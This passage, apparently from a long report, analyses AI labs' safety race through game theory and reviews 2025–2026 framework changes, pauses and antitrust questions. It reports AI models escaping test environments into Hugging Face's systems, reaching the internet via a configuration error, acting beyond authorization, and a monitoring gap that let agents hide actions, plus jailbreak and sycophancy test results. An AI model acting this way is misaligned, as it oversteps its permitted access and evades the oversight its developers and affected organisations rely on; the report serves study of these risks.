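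For the same reason, hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In a middle range of risk, the model's two firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other speeds up, but the threat works only if each firm would find out soon enough that the other had done so. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that independent evaluators who can see unreleased systems would help the firms find out sooner.

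### Why close competitors find it harder

Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are in a close race. A close race tempts each company to trade safety for speed, which makes *c* larger in the game. Each company also trusts its rival less, because it knows the rival feels the same temptation.

In the last row of the table of factors, *c* is 8 and the company needs to be only 20% sure that its rival will cooperate. If a close race raises *c* to 11, the company needs to be 50% sure, even though the race also gives the companies reason to trust each other less.

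A big difference between the value of winning and losing has a similar effect. It increases both the reward for cutting corners and what a company loses by being the only careful one. Hostility between rivals also increases exposure. Even without hostility, disagreement about the danger can make cooperation harder. If one company thinks the risks are small, a more cautious rival will expect it to cut corners, and will also worry about what happens if it wins.

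A company that is sure its rival will race may refuse to slow down even when slowing down would barely reduce its expected profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up and then resume racing. The pause would lower its expected profits by only about 1.5%, because it temporarily removes the risk of disaster, but that loss is enough to make the firm race from the start.

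In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, perhaps because it gave them a chance to catch up. This suggests that the company in second place may be the bigger safety concern. The evidence for this difference was weaker than for the effect of the opponent's last move, and its statistical significance depended on which variables the analysis included.

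### What two choices leave out

Askell and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications. One is that companies in the game either cooperate or defect, while real companies can spend any amount on safety. If a company cuts its testing time by a tenth, its managers may think they are still cooperating while its rival thinks they have defected. Without a clear line between the two, a rival doesn't know when to retaliate, and a company can gradually loosen its own standard for cooperating.

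An overconfident company may also defect by accident. The threat of punishment won't deter it, because it believes it is behaving well. It needs better information about its own systems, which none of the five factors directly covers.

Perfect knowledge about rivals is probably the most important simplifying assumption, because the repeated game above relies on it completely. If companies can't tell a breach from a misunderstanding, they have to choose between punishing innocent rivals and letting guilty ones go unpunished.

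The payoffs are also unknown. *Against racing to AGI* includes a similar table for countries, with a warning not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order shows whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and so whether trust could ever be enough, but not how much trust is needed. The four Stag Hunts in the table of factors have the same payoff order, yet their trust thresholds range from 1/5 to 2/3.

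The game is therefore more useful for finding ways to encourage cooperation than for predicting whether it will happen. The game can show that a fine makes cooperation more likely, but not whether the fine is large enough to bring it about.

### More companies and newcomers

The table has only two companies, and the number of developers could make a big difference. In their conclusion, Askell and colleagues left open whether the same problem would arise with a different number of developers, or with developers of a different kind.

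Suppose a company needs to be at least 50% sure that all of its rivals will be careful before it cooperates, because one careless developer would spoil the benefits for everyone. If it has one rival and is 80% sure that rival will be careful, it should cooperate. If it has four such rivals who decide independently, the chance that all of them will be careful is only 41%, so it would need to be about 84% sure of each one.

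One careless company doesn't always ruin cooperation for the rest. In a version of the race by Han and colleagues that allows any number of teams, the teams divide the market in proportion to their speed. If there are five teams and careless ones are 1.5 times as fast, each team gets 20% of the market when all are careful. If one is careless, each careful team still gets about 18%. If four are careless, the remaining careful team gets about 14%. A company that cares mainly about its market share could tolerate a few careless competitors, and may even benefit if customers abandon them once they are found out. It would have much less reason to tolerate them if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe or win the whole market.

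Newcomers are a harder problem, and Askell and colleagues said little about them. A company founded after its competitors reached an understanding never agreed to it, has no record they can judge it by, and has no history of cooperation to lose. If the established companies slow down to test their systems, they also make it easier for a newcomer to catch up. They might trust each other completely and still cut corners to stay ahead of future newcomers. A fine would apply to newcomers too, which is a strong argument for giving regulators a role even if the leading companies cooperate.

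### When the players are countries

Fines require an authority that can impose them. Governments can fine companies, but no comparable authority can fine governments. Askell and colleagues wrote about private companies. They left the differences between industrial and government-led development, and the role of governments when the problem crosses borders, for further research.

Later writers disagree about which game countries are playing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes both companies and countries as being in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where none can slow down alone, and identifies the lack of an outside enforcer as a basic obstacle to cooperation. It still concludes that countries have an international obligation to address the danger.

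*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to artificial superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as a Stag Hunt. Countries prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. The paper argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, since it could provoke a war between great powers or produce a system nobody can control. *Against racing to AGI* also rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the race, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

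These disagreements are mostly about the payoffs, which determine the game. If a country thinks it could win safely, *c* is greater than *a* and it faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it thinks even the winner would probably lose control of the technology, *c* falls and it may face a Stag Hunt. The same technology can also produce different games in different situations. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in risky strategic situations, treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and brinkmanship as Chicken.

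In a Stag Hunt, countries could make progress by verifying each other's restraint, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma they would first have to change the payoffs. A government that sees no way to change them may decide to race.

That decision can also affect the game between companies. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American policymakers routinely use the idea of a race with China to argue for light regulation at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But regulation is one of the main ways to reduce what a company gains by cutting corners. A government that gives it up to help its companies win an international race may leave those companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other.

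## Whether AI companies have behaved as the analysis predicts

Askell and colleagues' argument implies predictions about how AI companies will behave, though they did not present their paper as a forecast. By the end of 2026, the leading companies had published, revised and sometimes acted on enough safety commitments to allow a rough test of those predictions.

The best evidence for the argument would be a company weakening a safety commitment because of what its rivals are doing or what it expects them to do. The best evidence against it would be a company continuing to make substantial sacrifices for safety after seeing that its rivals aren't doing the same. Companies being careful together would be less informative, because that is consistent with the paper's argument if they trust each other enough.

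Restraint after an accident is also hard to interpret. If an AI company stops work because it fears a lawsuit or a scandal, it is behaving as Askell and colleagues would expect, since they thought similar fears keep drug companies careful.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level.

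If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires. It set three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, with evidence to back that up. OpenAI wrote that the last condition was there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

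OpenAI argued that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival offers one, a second adds less danger than the first. That argument is reasonable for any one release, but each careless release also makes the next one look less harmful.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a system with safeguards at 3. Under this rule, OpenAI could drop to 4, as long as it met the other conditions. If the rival had the same rule, it couldn't respond by dropping to 2, because OpenAI would still be stricter. The cuts would stop there, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team undercuts the other. But a rival with no such rule could drop to 2, and OpenAI could then drop to 3, so the least careful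 company would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI used the blunter phrase "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the phrase and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

A less conspicuous part of the framework may matter more in practice. An internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards for each new release are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

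The clause that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards because of a rival supports the 2019 argument only to a limited extent, since it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which was the first safety framework of this kind. Under the policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of capability, and would pause development if it couldn't. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

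Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now lists some safeguards that it will maintain whatever its rivals do. It also lists a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the argument of the 2019 paper. The company blamed "a collective action problem". It said that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out useful safety research. An executive also told TIME, in a remark that Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

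Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". The company weakened its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which fits Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem.

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but they depend on its rivals:

| What Anthropic has strong or clear evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
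|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

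The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, such as a model that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. The second row also requires every relevant rival to be careful, so one careless rival among them releases Anthropic from that promise. No row covers a close race with a careless rival, the case that most worried Askell and colleagues.

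Rivals were only part of the explanation. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

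Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, that described security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Any company would have this difficulty, but one with rivals would risk falling behind them while it waited for a solution.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had therefore already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They say Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could lower if others didn't match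 them, but under the 2026 version it starts from looser ones that it will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The strongest evidence for the 2019 argument is that, over two and a half years, Anthropic made its commitments more and more dependent on its rivals and gave competition as a main reason. But it did not lower its existing safeguards, including filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It weakened a promise about the future, which is not the same as spending less on safety today. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and version 3.4 (2026) still had an appendix on competitors.

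Companies may also blame competition for changes they wanted to make anyway. One test of their sincerity is whether they support rules that would bind every company. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was doing less to promote such rules than its own argument implied it should, though they acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult.

### Shorter tests and smaller changes

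A company can also cut safety work without changing its promises. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports were right, shorter reviews are what a race would produce, but they aren't necessarily worse. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It would run automated tests on every model the framework covered, followed by slower expert investigations when its internal safety group asked for them.

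That could be an efficient use of experts' time, or it could mean using less of it. The length of the reviews alone is weak evidence, so finding out would require comparing how many serious problems the old and new tests missed.

Anthropic had made changes in the opposite direction that are just as hard to interpret. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments of a model from three months of improvements to six, explaining that the old schedule had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee capable of stealing a model. Anthropic said the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address didn't depend much on that kind of theft.

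OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its framework in 2025. It had previously treated AI's ability to persuade people as a possible source of severe harm, but concluded that this risk didn't meet its new criteria and that other policies should deal with it.

No company named competition as the reason in any of these cases, so the cases don't meet the standard set out above. They may still be the kind of change that competition encourages. A company under pressure to release its next model has more reason to notice that a requirement is too strict than that it is too lax.

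The spread of safety frameworks seems to suggest the opposite. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top". It says the policy led it to develop better filters, and some other companies then introduced similar ones. This is encouraging, but publishing a framework requires little of a company, and while the number of frameworks rose, OpenAI and Anthropic made parts of theirs depend more on what rivals do.

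### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the 2019 argument comes from the second half of 2026, when both companies stopped some of their work.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introducing new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power to serve customers or build better models.

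Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and internal use of its most advanced models, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and reached another company's chatbot. It then assigned teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

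OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed. It also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. That restriction could set OpenAI back more than the pause did, since it has no end date.

OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI confirmed in a post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had held the model back, and acknowledged that its requirements slow its releases.

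OpenAI kept competing despite these measures. On 5 November, five weeks after training resumed, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model designed to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to more approved customers over the following weeks.

### Why the companies stopped

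The August and September pauses were costly, and OpenAI did not require a rival to pause too, which a simple version of the race to the bottom would not predict. But both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had reached systems outside the company, and the 2019 paper gives several reasons why even a company that cared only about profit would respond to such incidents.

OpenAI faced possible liability after the July incident. It reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, and any that suffered damage might have grounds to sue. Its reputation was also at risk, because the incidents and warnings from within the industry had brought AI safety to wide public attention. Regulators probably had some influence too. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing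 catastrophic risks, which makes it more awkward for a company to ignore its own framework.

OpenAI's own 2025 framework also required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it declared Astra its first Critical model. The August pause may show that a published commitment can restrain a company, but the late rewrite suggests that OpenAI's models were improving faster than it was preparing for them.

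The danger to OpenAI itself may explain the most. Askell and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that a company won't treat a disaster as harm only to others if it also hurts the company or its customers. A model that can break out of a test environment could damage OpenAI's own systems or disable the monitoring it relies on. Unlike pollution, this is a risk a selfish company has good reason to reduce. This explanation also fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms may slow down out of self-interest once the danger is high enough.

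GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample. OpenAI acted on test results before the public had access to the model, and the 2019 paper's definition of responsible development includes a willingness to delay a release. But OpenAI may have acted partly or entirely out of self-interest, since customers don't want an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, and another incident so soon after July would have been especially embarrassing.

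Anthropic's pause resembles OpenAI's in August. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions on other organizations' systems, so it had the same reasons to worry about its reputation and possible claims against it.

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their commitments about dangers they hadn't yet faced, but stopped work when their own models caused problems. This is roughly what one would expect from companies whose incentives to be careful become strong only after an accident. It is worrying if Askell and colleagues were right that the first failure of a very powerful system could be irreversible.

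### What outsiders can't see

Nobody knows what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have paused for two months instead of 11 days, or found the same flaws and resumed on the same date. Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause, or dropped it anyway because the thresholds were unclear. The companies' stated reasons are some evidence, but the companies chose which reasons to give.

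Most of the facts about the pauses also come from the companies. OpenAI reported how long it stopped, what it fixed and how well its monitoring worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

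The record is also biased toward companies that publish a lot. Anthropic's critics could compare the old and new versions of its policy line by line. Outsiders can't hold a company to a pause it never promised, and they may have nothing to compare if it quietly cuts its testing budget. The companies under the most pressure to cut corners could appear least in this evidence.

Better evidence may come from people who work inside the companies without being employed by them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR, would begin to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within. If these organizations stay for several releases, they might be able to tell whether OpenAI tests its models less when a rival is about to release one.

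## Four strategies for cooperation and the attempts to follow them

If companies neglect safety partly because they expect their rivals to, changing their behavior requires changing their expectations or their incentives. Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs, collaborating on research, opening more of AI development to outsiders, and rewarding high safety standards. They thought it was too early for detailed policies, but they considered all four strategies "robustly desirable", meaning that each would substantially improve at least one of the five factors and was unlikely to do the others much harm.

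### Correcting mistaken beliefs

People may think they can safely ignore the risks of AI, or care more about beating a rival than about how well they do themselves. They may also believe that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. A company that makes this last mistake overestimates what it would lose by being careful alone and what it would gain by cutting corners, so correcting the mistake helps with two factors, low exposure and low advantage. Better information about the benefits of safe AI and the harms of a careless race can help with shared upside and shared downside.

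Companies also need to know what the others believe. Two companies may fear the same disaster, but if each thinks the other is unconcerned, each will expect the other to cut corners. A public statement can help, because everyone who signs it can see who else has signed. Askell and colleagues cited the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI progress might outrun people's ability to control it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. But the employees committed only themselves, not their companies.

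This strategy works only if the truth is more encouraging than what companies already believe. If a rival really is racing, accurate information about it will make cooperation less likely.

Askell and colleagues also warned against needlessly adversarial language about AI development, because it can be self-fulfilling. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) shows how hard that advice is to follow. In the essay, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he also said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state-run China Daily objected that a safety framework can't really be global if it leaves China out.

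### Working together on research

Askell and colleagues suggested that companies work together on benchmarks, datasets for safety research, defenses against AI-generated fakes, and mathematical proofs of what AI systems will do. If two companies solve a safety problem together, both need fewer resources to be careful. Each also learns what the other is working on, which can increase trust. Joint projects in areas such as health let both companies benefit from cooperating.

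In 2019 there was little active collaboration of this kind. Companies had trouble separating their research from their product plans, and some safety work was too sensitive to share.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to support safety research and share good practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That could help a company fix a flaw that a competitor had already found. But the Forum is not a regulator and can't stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

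OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but its own reasoning models were generally better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

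Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in long simulated conversations. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with requests such as planning an attack. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Both companies published results that made a competitor look better than themselves, which is a good sign. But each chose its own tests and may already have used them to improve its own models. The results also did not cover unreleased models, or how much either company would spend on safety the following year. They are therefore only weak evidence about whether a rival will cooperate in future.

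The two companies remained competitors. Early that August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude because of how OpenAI's staff had been using it, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. Allowing a competitor to run safety tests is close to what Askell and colleagues meant by cooperation.

### Opening development step by step

Askell and colleagues thought openness was critical to trust, but they did not want companies to publish everything. Companies should keep private data private and not release systems that people could easily misuse. They may also have good reason to protect code that is closely tied to their own infrastructure. Full transparency doesn't guarantee accountability either, because someone can have all of a system's code and still not understand why it behaves as it does. A regulator may be able to hold the company to account with much less information.

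They suggested more limited steps. A company could publish how it makes decisions, explain why it released or withheld a system, let visitors into its lab, or pay outsiders to find bugs. A company that can see what its rivals are doing has less reason to fear being the only careful one, and cheating is harder to hide.

They argued that openness works best if companies increase it gradually and in turn. Suppose two companies each have information worth 10 points to the other. If one hands over everything at once, it could lose all 10 points and get nothing back. If they exchange the information in ten equal parts, the first company risks only one point before it finds out whether its rival will reciprocate. But this doesn't work for every secret, since a rival may be able to copy an important technique after seeing it once.

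The companies have become somewhat more open since 2019. Several publish safety frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to work with outside evaluators inside their companies.

### Rewarding high standards

Askell and colleagues write that good incentives could improve all five factors at once. The simplest incentives are social, such as praising careful companies and criticizing careless ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei described using recruitment this way. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few of these messages, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

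Amodei calls this kind of pressure a "Race to the Top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objected that Anthropic is simultaneously pulling its competitors into a race to superintelligence.

Another possible reward is early access to the newest computer chips, which would help a careful developer regain some of the speed it had given up. But it would mean little to a company that designs its own chips.

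Standards can also change what companies stand to gain. OpenAI gave the example of a European rule requiring electronics manufacturers to use lead-free solder. Manufacturers that comply have little to fear from one that doesn't, because it can't sell its products in the European Union. The USB standard needs even less enforcement, since a company that ignores it makes products that don't fit most devices. An unsafe AI system usually has no such compatibility problem, so AI safety standards would need enforcement, as the solder rule does.

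A month before the 2019 paper came out, OpenAI (2019) sent comments on AI standards to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI wrote that experts didn't yet agree on how to assure the safety of an AI system, so it mostly asked for help developing tests. It proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" with computers for evaluating systems, a small robotics facility, and a set of software tests that anyone could use. One kind of test would put a simulated agent in a virtual world full of hazards and check whether it could learn its task without causing harm. A factory might one day require its robots' software to pass such a test.

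OpenAI also wanted NIST to set standards for forecasts about AI. Forecasters would have to give a probability and a deadline, and would build up a public record of their accuracy. The US AI Safety Institute was founded within NIST in 2023. Since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it works with companies to test advanced models.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those results. This could produce more expertise and faster rules than a government agency could manage alone. The danger is that companies would hire the most lenient regulator. To prevent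 that, the government would have to check the results and revoke the licenses of regulators that failed, so it would still need considerable expertise.

Companies could also make winning less important by agreeing to share the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4. If a company that wins by cutting corners has to give 3 points to its careful rival, *c* falls to 9 and *b* rises to 3. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each company should cooperate if it is at least 50% sure that the other will.

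Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published the best-known proposal for sharing the gains, the Windfall Clause, in 2020, after Askell and colleagues had cited it as work in progress. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a significant share of the world economy. The money would benefit humanity in general rather than the company's rivals. The clause would reduce the reward for cutting corners, but it could not by itself make caution the better choice, because the company would owe the money however it had won and would still keep more by winning than by losing.

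### What antitrust law allows

Several of these ideas require agreements between competitors, which are suspect under antitrust law. Brundage and colleagues explained the American rules in an appendix to the 2020 report. Some agreements are illegal outright, such as those that fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm they do to competition.

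Courts have consistently rejected safety as a defense for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers argued that price competition among its members would be dangerous. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided to protect competition. Brundage and colleagues listed slower progress among the harms that a collaboration can cause, and an agreement to slow AI development would cause that harm on purpose.

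But competitors can still do a lot together. In 2014, US antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, as long as companies kept prices, customers and business plans out of it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI safety, but warns that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Roughly, the position in the United States looks like this:

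| What competing AI companies agree to do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of a security threat | Low |
| Develop a safety test together | Usually low, if they keep business plans out of it |
| Adopt a common safety standard | Moderate, and higher if it shuts out competitors |
| Slow development or delay releases | High |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Almost certainly illegal |

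Askell and colleagues relied on guidelines for collaborations between competitors that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued in 2000. The two agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. The law stayed the same, but companies lost the government's explanation of how it would apply the law. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into such collaborations, and the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and the head of its antitrust division had invited AI companies to discuss their concerns.

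Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A law on cooperative research also offers partial protection for agreements to slow down, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust specialists considered whether companies should be allowed to slow down together for safety. Most opposed having Congress create a special exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

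Lawyers disagree about whether existing law could allow an agreement to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and therefore helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had made things difficult for themselves by talking about slowing down. He told Clubic, in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, that they could have emphasized joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence.

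Antitrust law can also protect safety. Several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agreed to do only the legal minimum on safety could face similar penalties.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, rather than asking their companies to slow down, because each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race seemed to have paused, but the companies had no formal agreement.

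On 12 September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each leading company would admit independent evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

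He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two would now give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. Clubic reported his argument that AI companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. That is true of dangers customers can see and care about,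 but Askell and colleagues wrote mostly about dangers that customers can't judge or that fall on other people.

By 21 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development, which the subscribers said would make their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware reported that the plaintiffs traced the agreement to the July statement. The statement seems weak evidence of one, since individual employees signed it and it was addressed to the government. The executives' public support for Amodei's plan seems stronger evidence, but they could support the proposal without agreeing to carry it out.

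The next steps were mostly unilateral. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation for developers at or near the frontier (those with the most advanced models). Mynavi News describes the proposal in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Regulators could stop them from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After a large improvement in capability, a company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build a more capable one, to give people time to study it.

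Anthropic took some steps on its own. It delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders have little way to check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. It also released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That makes the delay fairly believable, though its exact length is uncertain.

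If the delay is real, it is some evidence against the race to the bottom. In February, Anthropic had abandoned its general promise to pause, yet it postponed an important project without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a rival that can't verify the delay has little reason to delay its own work in response.

### Protecting the leaders from newcomers

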